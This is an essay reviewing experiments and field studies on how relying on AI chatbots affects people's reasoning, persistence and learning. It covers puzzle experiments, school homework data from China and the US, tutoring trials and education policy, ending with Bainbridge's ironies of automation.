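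To explain their results, Shaw and Nave add AI as "System 3" to the distinction Daniel Kahneman popularised between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that AI now influences decisions as much as the other two systems. The results can be explained without a third system, because people have always taken answers from sources they trust. None of the participants got advice from another person, so it is unclear whether they would have followed a confident friend as often as they followed the AI.

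### When it pays to defer

On Shaw and Nave's rounded figures, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If *p* is the proportion of questions that the chatbot gets right, access raises average accuracy whenever

25*p* > 15(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 40*p* > 15, or *p* > 0.375 (about 0.36 with the unrounded figures), so a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time would still improve the average score. In the experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it scored about 51% overall, compared with 46% for those without it.

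The threshold is low partly because a wrong answer from the chatbot often did not lower people's scores. A man who would have wrongly answered 10 cents on his own scores no worse when the chatbot gives him that answer, but he gains when it gives him the correct answer of 5 cents.

The researchers had to instruct GPT-4o to make these mistakes. Outside the laboratory, chatbots do much better on such puzzles, so someone who wants the right answer quickly would do well to accept the chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave agree, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational."

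The same policy also lets errors through. Suppose a woman consults a chatbot that is right 95 times in 100. If she accepts wrong answers at the rate people did in the first experiment, she will accept four of the five wrong ones. Nearly all the answers she accepts will be right, so she will have little reason to start checking. This calculation assumes she is as careful as people were with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and she might be less careful with a more reliable one.

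People also had little sense of when the chatbot had misled them. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without. Some of that gap was justified because they also scored higher, but only by about 5 points. People who had received more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

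The break-even calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each mistake the chatbot caused did ten times as much harm as each one it prevented, the condition would be 25*p* > 150(1 − *p*), and the chatbot would have to be correct about 86% of the time. A hospital might accept a few new errors in exchange for many small improvements, but not if those errors killed people.

The calculation is even harder to apply to the father who found the vape. Nobody can say how often a chatbot is right about whether to confront a daughter, because there is no set of correct answers to compare its advice with. He also can't check the advice in a few seconds, as he could check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding the two prices. But he knows his daughter and probably has views about her that he would not give up easily, while few people have firm views about the price of a ball. Shaw and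 Nave list moral judgement among the kinds of thinking future research should test.

### Who checks the answer

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of questions right when it was accurate and 12% when it was wrong. An accurate chatbot can therefore offset the effect of time pressure, but the person's accuracy then depends almost entirely on the chatbot's.

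The third experiment tested whether people would check the chatbot's answers more if they had a reason to. It recruited 450 people online, offered some of them 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told those same people immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% among people without rewards or feedback.

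The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly. The last column repeats the break-even calculation for each group with the unrounded figures.

| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

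Rewards and feedback improved accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong. But they improved it just as much on questions without AI, so a wrong answer could reduce accuracy more for people who were trying hard. A chatbot that was right half the time did not help them. These results suggest that the better someone reasons alone, the more accurate an AI has to be before it is worth following. The accuracy required is a rough estimate, because each person in the third experiment answered only one question without AI.

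Shaw and Nave tested rewards and feedback only in combination, so it is unclear which mattered. Feedback may have worked by showing people that this particular chatbot made mistakes. People seldom get that kind of feedback in everyday life. A father who follows a chatbot's advice may never find out whether another approach would have gone better.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following one. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot might have led people to report more trust.

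People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers in the first experiment and in the combined data from all three, though this link did not appear in the second. In the combined data, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also less likely to follow wrong answers. It makes sense that someone who can solve the puzzle will notice that 10 cents is wrong. Someone who can't has more to gain from following the chatbot but is less able to spot its mistakes. Human oversight therefore probably works best when the overseers could have done the task themselves.

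### Ten minutes of help with fractions

The puzzles show how people treat an AI's answers while they can use it, but not whether using it makes them worse at reasoning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, which began with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and became harder. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant, GPT-5, for the first 12 problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. People in both groups could skip any problem, and those who got one wrong saw the correct solution.

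People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems on average, compared with 73% for those who had worked alone throughout. The assistant users also skipped 20% of these problems, while the others skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence, because there was no penalty for a wrong guess.

This comparison had a serious flaw in how it excluded participants. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. They also excluded people who failed an attention check. Together, these rules removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more people with weak math skills probably remained in the AI group. If everyone excluded were counted as scoring zero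 on the last three problems, both groups would average about 0.55. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the exclusions could have produced much of the gap.

Liu and colleagues corrected the problem in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. This time they removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples and took it away at the same point as the AI, so that both groups lost something from their screens.

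The gap shrank, but people who had used AI still solved a smaller share of the final problems than the others did (0.71 against 0.77, d = −0.19, p = 0.02). With three problems each, that is roughly one extra failure for every five or six people. Those who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems (0.10 against 0.07), but this difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.24).

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admissions test. One question paired a text arguing that video game tournaments are not sports with a text arguing that they are, and asked how the second author would respond to the first. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. Among the 168 people left after exclusions, those who had used AI answered 76% of the final three questions correctly, compared with 89%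 for those who had not. They also skipped more questions (8% compared with 1%). Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips because that is too fast to have read the texts.

The reading experiment came closest of the three to testing critical thinking, because people had to follow an argument and see what an opponent would object to, but it was also the smallest. Across the three experiments, the evidence that people solved fewer problems without AI is more consistent than the evidence on persistence, which is mixed.

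### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The people who asked for answers also skipped more problems.

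People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results can't establish that hints are harmless and answers harmful. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it, solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the people without AI, although both groups had worked through the earlier problems alone. Most of that difference probably comes from the kind of person who chooses not to use an available assistant. The people who asked for answers may likewise have already been less interested in fractions. The groups had scored similarly on the three problems at the start, but those may have been too easy to reveal a difference in effort.

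A better experiment would randomly give some people an assistant that provides only hints and others one that provides only answers.

Even the randomised results fit more than one explanation. People without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, and one of the three final problems in each fractions experiment was identical to one they had already worked on. Many people in the AI group had only copied the AI's answer to that problem. They may have reasoned as well as ever but missed the practice, which would be called missed learning rather than deskilling in the terms used for skills generally.

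Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI could reduce persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that a minute of work is too long. They may also never find out how much they can do by themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them.

Participants in the experiments also used AI for only about ten minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, so the results can't show lasting harm. The researchers told them that their pay did not depend on correct answers, which gave them less reason to struggle with (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4) than a nurse has to calculate a dose correctly. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects could build up over months or years, but testing this requires longer studies, such as those of students who do their homework with AI.

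### Students who learned more with AI

An experiment with a delayed test found the opposite. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont into supervised computer rooms in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help, and 204 of the students returned about a week later for a ten-question test and another essay, again without AI.

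Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Each gain equals 0.27 standard deviations. About a third of the students allowed to use AI never used the ChatGPT account provided, so the benefit to those who did was probably larger.

The essays improved later than the test scores. Students with access to AI wrote essays of roughly the same quality as students without it. A week later, when nobody had AI, the students who had used it earlier wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. Their essays also seemed better overall, but that difference could have been due to chance.

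Cheating may account for part of the immediate gain. Proctors' observations and students' own admissions showed that about 5% of students without AI broke the rules on the first test, and the rate was nearly 13 percentage points higher among those allowed to use AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a third of the difference in scores. Cheating doesn't easily explain why the students allowed to use AI still knew more a week later.

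A more likely reason is how they spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with AI spent less of that time drafting and more of it reading and searching. In their chat logs, they most often asked the AI to explain a concept. They also enjoyed the task more.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the tasks differed. A student can learn how gene editing works from a good explanation, whether from a book, a teacher or ChatGPT, but learning to add fractions takes practice. The Middlebury tests mainly measured whether students knew and understood the subject, though the essays required some analysis.

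Contractor and Reyes also compared students who had AI do the work with those who used it to understand the subject. Students who had AI do the work wrote much better essays while they had it, but the advantage had vanished a week later. On the delayed test, they were 0.19 standard deviations ahead of students without AI, while those who used it to understand were 0.29 ahead. The difference is small, and so are both groups. Only about two dozen students seem to have mostly had AI do the work, and they chose to do so, as in the fractions experiment. The comparison weakly supports the popular advice to use AI as a tutor.

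The students with the lowest grades seemed to gain least from AI, although the estimates for these subgroups are imprecise. If that pattern is real, a college that allows AI could raise its average while leaving its weakest students further behind.

Students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their delayed test scores by 25 percentage points, about five times the measured effect. Those who had used it guessed about 4 points, which was close.

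The laboratory setting favoured AI in one respect. Students had to stay for an hour and had little else to do, so those who saved time on drafting spent it on reading. At home they might have finished early and gone out. Contractor and Reyes therefore say that their results do not imply that widespread use of AI will increase learning overall.

They also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average, but the results varied widely. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, such as the Turkish school experiment, while gains often came from AI that coached students or worked under a teacher's guidance. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI makes people learn less.

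### Brain recordings of essay writers

A much smaller study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), has influenced the public debate far more. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays on questions such as whether people should always think before they speak. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Each participant wrote three essays in the same way over several months.

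Participants wore caps with electrodes that measured tiny changes in voltage at the scalp. The researchers calculated connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had more trouble quoting from them.

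Little of this is surprising. A politician can seldom quote a speech that an aide wrote, but that doesn't mean their memory has declined. Weaker connectivity isn't necessarily bad either. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more activity can indicate deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload. She said the study did not show "dumbness in the brain, no stupidity, no brain on vacation."

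The claim of lasting harm depends on a fourth session, in which 18 participants swapped conditions. People who had written three essays with ChatGPT then wrote one without it, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues suggested that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt". Each group had only nine people, as Science Chronicle (2025) pointed out.

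In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimated that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also found that the original paper did not clearly explain how it had corrected for running up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes, enough for dozens to look significant by chance. The paper also contradicted itself about the fourth session. It reported in one place that the people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than those who had just started using it, and in another that they did so less accurately.

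Everyone in the fourth session also wrote about a topic they had already covered, and familiarity with the topic could change brain activity regardless of AI. Stanković and colleagues recommend a comparison group that repeats a topic with the same tool as before. The people who had always worked without tools had also practised writing that way three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study.

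People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as accurately as those who used no tools, which also fits poorly with the idea of a debt that grows as people hand over more work. Stanković and colleagues think the results may reflect where people directed their attention during the task, and see no strong evidence of a difference in the ability to learn. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's problems are conceptual as well as technical.

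However, when people who had written without tools started using ChatGPT, their brain connectivity increased. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that this is the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna thinks it may matter when students start to use AI. Perhaps someone who has already worked out an argument engages more with what a chatbot adds to it. Researchers could test this by having some students draft an essay before consulting ChatGPT and others consult it first, then asking both groups to write about a new topic without it.

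## Students who do homework with AI

Laboratory experiments on reasoning last minutes or hours, and the researchers decide who gets the AI. Most students use it at home, unsupervised, for months or years, so the harm could be larger or smaller than a short experiment suggests. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure this harm. It uses 30 months of school records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China.

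### Comparing changes instead of scores

Students in the county sit closed-book exams every month. They do their weekend homework through an online platform that records when they open and submit each assignment. In a June 2025 survey, the local education bureau asked them when they had first used generative AI. Around 80% had used it by then, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, while almost none had in September 2022, when the records begin.

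Comparing users' exam scores with non-users' could mislead, because the two groups may have differed before anyone used AI. Comparing users' scores before and after could also mislead, because the later exam may have been easier. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing how much each group changed. In this invented example, some students start using AI in October:

| Group | September exam | April exam | Change |
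|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in October | 101 | 83 | −18 |
| Never used AI | 100 | 102 | +2 |

The April exam was easier, since students without AI gained 2 points. Without AI, the AI users would presumably have gained 2 points as well, but they lost 18, so the estimated effect of AI is −18 − 2 = −20 points. The main assumption, known as parallel trends, is that the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount if neither had used AI.

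Strömberg and colleagues repeated this calculation for students who started in each month and averaged the results. They scaled scores so that students who were not using AI averaged 100.

### Better homework and worse exams

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been. Their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. Their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. The drop in exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off, perhaps because students needed time to learn how to use a general chatbot for homework.

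Two entrance exams matter far more to these students than the monthly tests. The Zhongkao, at the end of grade 9, decides which high school they attend, and the Gaokao, at the end of grade 12, decides which university. Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the Zhongkao and 18% lower on the Gaokao. Across all users, scores were only about 7% lower on each exam, since most had started more recently and the exams cover several years of work. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the monthly tests because students sit each entrance exam once, and the "before" score has to come from a different test.

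The monthly losses averaged 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. This is surprising because students reported using AI most for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and much less for other subjects. Students in grades 7 to 9 lost more than older students (24% versus 17%), and the top third of students lost more than the bottom third (24% versus 16%). Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, while those who reported using it for five hours or more lost 30%.

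How students did their homework seems to matter a great deal. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% averaged under 50 minutes per assignment, faster than almost anyone without AI. They got high marks for homework and very low marks in exams, as one would expect if a chatbot did the work. Strömberg and colleagues call this homework outsourcing. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and they had not been better students beforehand.

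Some people take this last result to mean that AI is harmless if students keep studying. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay highly critical of AI in schools, objects that comparing only students who study equally long leaves out the main way AI does damage. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI had no effect, but the comparison still helps explain the effect. It suggests that students do worse because they skip work, not because they have a chatbot beside them while they do it. It can't prove this, because students who keep studying despite having a chatbot may differ in other ways, such as having a parent who sits with them.

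The same essay says that about half of all students had handed their homework over to AI completely. In the paper, that figure applies only to students who had used AI for more than five months.

### Doubts about the size of the loss

A fall of 20% is 1.4 standard deviations of the average exam score. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical AI user would score lower than about 92% of non-users. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the effect extraordinarily large by the standards of education research, and contrasts it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

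The loss looks so large partly because it is measured in standard deviations, and scores averaged over seven to nine subjects vary less than scores in one subject. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, which is still very large.

The arithmetic raises a question of its own, however. Strömberg and colleagues say that averaging roughly halves the standard deviation. For eight subjects that vary equally, with an average correlation of *r* between them, this requires

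(1 + 7*r*)/8 = 1/4

so *r* is about 0.14. In other words, students in this county who were good at physics were hardly more likely than others to be good at mathematics or English. In most schools the link is much stronger, and with a correlation of 0.6, averaging would reduce the standard deviation by only a fifth. The paper does not explain why the subjects are so weakly related. Its background data also contain an oddity: enrolment records put about three-quarters of the families on less than 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month, in a county that produces nearly $6,000 per person a year. Neither point shows that the main result is wrong, but both are reasons for other researchers to examine the data.

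Another weakness is that the starting dates come from students' memories. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each app, but nobody knows how many did. A student who remembers that his marks fell sharply in the autumn might date his AI use to then for that reason. The homework records, which do not depend on memory, are reassuring because they show students speeding up from about the month they said they started using AI.

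The earliest reported start dates are harder to believe. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that students lost about 25% after five months of AI use in early 2023, but only 16% by June 2025. The first estimate comes from students who said they had started in September or October 2022. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November that year, and Doubao came out the following August. Earlier language models existed, but they were worse at homework and hard to access from China. If these students started later than they said, they had used AI for less than five months and should have lost less, not more.

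This makes the apparent improvement over time uncertain. Strömberg and colleagues find the same decline when they follow only the students who reported starting in October 2022, and suggest that students or teachers adapted. But that group's reported start dates are the least credible. The two-year losses on the entrance exams also depend on people who said they had started by June 2023, when few students in the county were using AI.

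Students also chose when to start using AI. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another province. The child may turn to AI because nobody is at home to help, and do worse at school because the parents are gone. Strömberg and colleagues reply that large falls are extremely rare among students without AI. They found only five whose scores dropped by more than 20% over six months. Events like the parents leaving therefore can't explain the whole effect, though Demombynes thinks they may explain a small part of it.

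Students who never try AI when 80% of their schoolmates do may also be an unusual comparison group. They may have stricter parents, for instance. But before the others started using AI, the two groups had similar backgrounds and almost the same exam scores, and their scores followed the same trend. The loss is also 20% when the comparison group is students who had not yet started using AI.

The result also held up in several other checks. Different statistical methods give nearly identical estimates. On county-wide exams, which teachers could not make easier for their own classes, the loss was 23%. Students without AI did no worse in classes where more of their classmates used it. Students who later used AI had done no better or worse than the rest on the 2022 Zhongkao. These checks address how the researchers analysed the data, so they are less help if the dates or scores are unreliable.

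### What should have happened to the county's average

If 80% of students use AI and each one's score falls by 20%, the average score of all students should fall by 0.8 × 20%, or 16%. Many students in the county had started using AI too recently to have lost that much. Strömberg and colleagues therefore estimate that AI had lowered the county's average by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024 and by 9.9% by June 2025.

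The paper does not show whether the average fell like this. It reports an average of 95.5 for all students and months combined, which is consistent with the estimates, but it does not chart the county's scores month by month. Such a chart would be hard to interpret, because teachers write new exams each time and may have made them easier. The entrance exams would allow a better test because every student in the province takes the same ones. If the estimates are right, a county where AI spread early should have fallen behind counties where it spread late.

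A fall of nearly 10% should also have been noticeable in a place where exams decide so much. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that teachers missed it because each sees only one subject, and one student's score in a subject often drops sharply for ordinary reasons. But a teacher with more than 50 students in a class would have seen most of their scores drop within a year or so, and those ordinary reasons wouldn't explain a drop across most of a class.

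The direction of the effect is easier to accept than its size. Students who let a chatbot do their homework are likely to learn less, and exam scores fell most among those who used AI most. But the homework time they saved was only 5 to 6% of their weekly study time. For that to lower their exam scores by 20%, homework must be unusually valuable, or the same students must also have stopped working in other ways.

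### Word problems and graphs in American data

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), an American study, avoids the problem of remembered dates by comparing types of question instead of types of student. It uses records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, where four of the five authors work. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but this is much harder with a problem that requires reading a graph and moving parts of it on the screen.

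After ChatGPT appeared, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems. Over eleven quarters, it fell by 27% among college students, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, but did not change among fifth-graders. In a college placement test that uses similar questions, unsupervised students also sped up on word problems, but supervised students did not. If students had become quicker at word problems, supervised students should have sped up too.

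To find out whether students had learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 70% of students used to answer correctly, about 64% would now, though the true figure could be anywhere from 57% to just under 70%.

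In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain why performance fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. The rise almost certainly reflects AI, but the fall could have a separate cause. If students' reading had worsened since the pandemic, for example, performance would fall more on word problems than on graph questions. Performance on the two kinds of question had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, which is some evidence against this explanation.

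This loss is much smaller than the one in China. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the American one averages over all students, including those who never used AI. But together they make it likely that many students have already lost some knowledge through outsourcing, and less likely that the typical loss is as high as 20%.

### A chatbot that gives hints

A chatbot can also be set up so that outsourcing is difficult. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the Turkish school experiment, in which nearly a thousand high-school pupils practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints, or no AI. Both chatbots ran on the language model GPT-4. Pupils with the plain chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam.

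The tutor raised practice scores by 127%, far more than the plain chatbot did. In the exam without AI, the tutor group did about as well as pupils who had never had AI, so the hints prevented nearly all of the harm but produced no measurable gain in learning.

The tutor also had information that the plain chatbot lacked. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers gave it the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and told it not to reveal the whole solution. This made the tutor less likely to be wrong, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accurate help. Accuracy alone seems unlikely to protect pupils who only copy, though.

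The 17% loss is close to the 22% loss in mathematics that Strömberg and colleagues found, and they treat this as support for their estimate. But the two losses are different, because the Turkish pupils were tested on one lesson in the same 90-minute session as the practice, while the 22% loss applies to everything students learned in six months.

At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and his colleagues found that students could learn more from an AI tutor than from a good class, and in less time. They built a chatbot called PS2 Pal for an introductory physics course and compared it with "active learning" lessons, in which students work on problems together while a lecturer gives feedback. According to The Hechinger Report, the tutor encouraged students to attempt each problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin had given it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class.

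Much of the teaching was therefore Kestin's own, delivered to each student at the right moment. His students were also motivated, and the experiment covered only particular lessons. It shows what a carefully prepared tutor can do for people who want to learn physics, but we can't predict from it what a thirteen-year-old will do at home when choosing between that tutor and a chatbot that simply gives answers. Strömberg and colleagues point out that tutoring apps are already cheap or free in China, and that most students in the county they studied used general chatbots instead.

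Guided use of AI in ordinary classes may have little effect on exam scores. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes two sections of an economics course with the same lectures and exams. Students in the section with structured AI use were more engaged and confident, but scored no higher. That section had 29 students, too few to reliably detect a modest gain or loss.

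### The Bocconi and OpenAI experiment

In August 2026 OpenAI publicised a more favourable result from Bocconi University in Milan. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), 1,053 first-year students had 45 minutes to recommend how to get alumni to notice and buy the university's merchandise. Some classes could use ChatGPT, some first received a short training session in causal reasoning, some had both and some had neither.

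The training was a game that taught students to set out chains of cause and effect, explain why each link should hold, and state what would show they were wrong. The other students played the same game without the instruction.

Master's students then graded the recommendations from 1 to 5. Access to ChatGPT raised the grade by 0.86 points, from about 2.1. About half of this gain remained after the researchers accounted for the number of ideas, the logic and the style of writing, so ChatGPT had probably improved the advice as well as the prose. The training did not raise grades, but it led students to explain their reasoning more and to propose ideas that differed more from other people's, even when they also had ChatGPT.

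Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a skill they have learned even when a capable tool is available. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because students wrote their recommendations minutes after the training and the researchers had explicitly asked them to apply it. They also looked for signs of reasoning in the finished text, part of which ChatGPT may have written. For example, a student who had just learned to ask what would prove an idea wrong could have asked ChatGPT that question.

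Nobody tested the students afterwards without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether ChatGPT strengthened or weakened their own abilities. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether students learned the substance of their better answers or only got it from ChatGPT. The results are also less precise than the number of students suggests, because the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and only three classes had ChatGPT without the training.

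OpenAI has an interest in the result. It sells ChatGPT Edu, the version the students used, and four of the paper's twelve authors worked for it as employees or contractors. OpenAI's own account, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), is less cautious than the paper. It says students "weren't simply handing over their assignments" because they still had to decide what to ask and what to submit, but a student who pastes in the question and submits the reply has made those decisions too.

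Five months earlier, OpenAI had announced tools for measuring how ChatGPT affects students over time. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) quotes the company's view that what matters is whether gains "remain durable". Contractor and Reyes' small experiment at Middlebury College tested students again a week later without AI, so by that standard it is better evidence in ChatGPT's favour than the Bocconi experiment.

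The Bocconi result does reveal a problem for teachers. If ChatGPT can raise a beginner's grade by almost a full point, teachers can learn less about the beginner from that grade. Among AI users in the Chinese county who had above-average homework marks, those with higher marks tended to score lower on exams, so a parent who checked only the homework would have thought the children learning least were doing best.

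### Limits on AI in schools

Governments have begun to restrict AI in education, for different reasons. In May 2025, China's Ministry of Education issued guidelines under which primary pupils may not use open-ended AI generation on their own, though teachers may use it with them in class. Older pupils have more freedom, but no pupil may hand in a chatbot's output as homework. The primary school rule is meant to make sure children learn to write sentences and work out sums before a machine can do it for them.

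The evidence suggests that older children need such protection more urgently. In the ALEKS data, fifth-graders had not changed how they worked, while high-school students had changed the most. In the Chinese county, students in grades 7 to 9 lost more than those in grades 10 to 12, and high-school teachers said that older students did more of their work under supervision. A twelve-year-old who is home alone with a phone can have AI do her homework, and a rule about schools does little to prevent that.

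Chinese AI companies also disable their products during the entrance exams, according to *The 50 Percent Problem*. This keeps the exam fair, but it comes too late to help a student who has let a chatbot do two years of homework.

A 2024 California law requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications. A student who thinks his grade is unfair can therefore take it up with a person responsible for it, and a college can't replace its lecturers with software to save money. But the law does not stop the instructor from letting AI write the lectures and mark the essays, so a course could have a human instructor who does very little of the teaching.

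Heavy use of AI by teachers may harm their pupils even when the teachers remain in the room. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI tool, which most of them used to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their pupils became less motivated (by 0.11 standard deviations) and found the courses less enjoyable and interesting. The effect is small, but it gives some support to the Vatican's belief that pupils respond to what a teacher personally puts into a class.

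Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer pupils' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act cites the unreliability of such systems and the imbalance of power between schools and pupils as reasons for the ban, which has little to do with how well pupils reason. A girl who looks bored in history may be thinking, or worrying about her parents' divorce, and the software can't tell which. Better software might remove that objection, but she still couldn't refuse to be monitored, because she has to attend school and the school has power over her.

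The Act still allows AI to mark exams or select applicants, subject to its rules for high-risk systems. The EU therefore permits a system that could help decide a pupil's future but forbids one that would only tell a teacher about the pupil's mood. That makes sense if the purpose is to keep some things about a child private, but not if it is to limit the authority of machines.

In the United States the argument is mostly about whether chatbots belong in classrooms at all. Axios reports that schools that would have banned ChatGPT a few years ago are now adopting tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Khan Academy, partly to prepare students for work. Opposition has grown too. *The 50 Percent Problem* calls generative AI "cognitive cancer" and endorses psychologist Dan Willingham's proposed rule that students should use AI only for what they already know how to do.

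Supporters of AI in education often relied on a widely shared review of 51 studies, which reported that ChatGPT greatly improved learning. Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned* reports that the publisher, Springer Nature, retracted the review in 2026 over discrepancies in the analysis. The retraction does not show that AI harms learning, but people who relied on the review need better evidence.

Willingham's rule suits skills that need practice, such as adding fractions, and it would have protected many of the students in China. Applied strictly, it would also have kept the Harvard students from a tutor that taught them physics they did not know, and the Middlebury students from explanations they still remembered a week later. A school could instead allow chatbots that explain and give hints but forbid those that supply answers. This is feasible to enforce in a supervised classroom but very difficult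 at home.

Strömberg and colleagues propose giving more weight to closed-book exams, so that students who outsource their homework face consequences. Their own data suggest that this may not be enough. University admission for these students already depends on the Gaokao alone, a closed-book exam, yet most of those who had used AI for more than a few months were still outsourcing their homework. They may not have known how much this was harming their learning. In the Turkish experiment, pupils who had learned less with the plain chatbot did not realise it.

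## Doctors and programmers who work with AI

A doctor who loses a skill can harm patients, while a student who lets a chatbot do the homework mostly harms himself. The loss of a doctor's skill also weakens any limit on AI that relies on a person to recognise its mistakes.

### The person left watching the machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automated whatever they could, so the human operator's remaining jobs were to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation left people badly prepared for both.

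An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails. The failure also makes the job harder than it used to be.

Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Bainbridge calls judging a machine's decisions "an impossible task" even for an operator who stays alert, because the company installed the machine on the grounds that it decides better than he does.

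She also worried about the next generation. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, and their successors would not have that experience.

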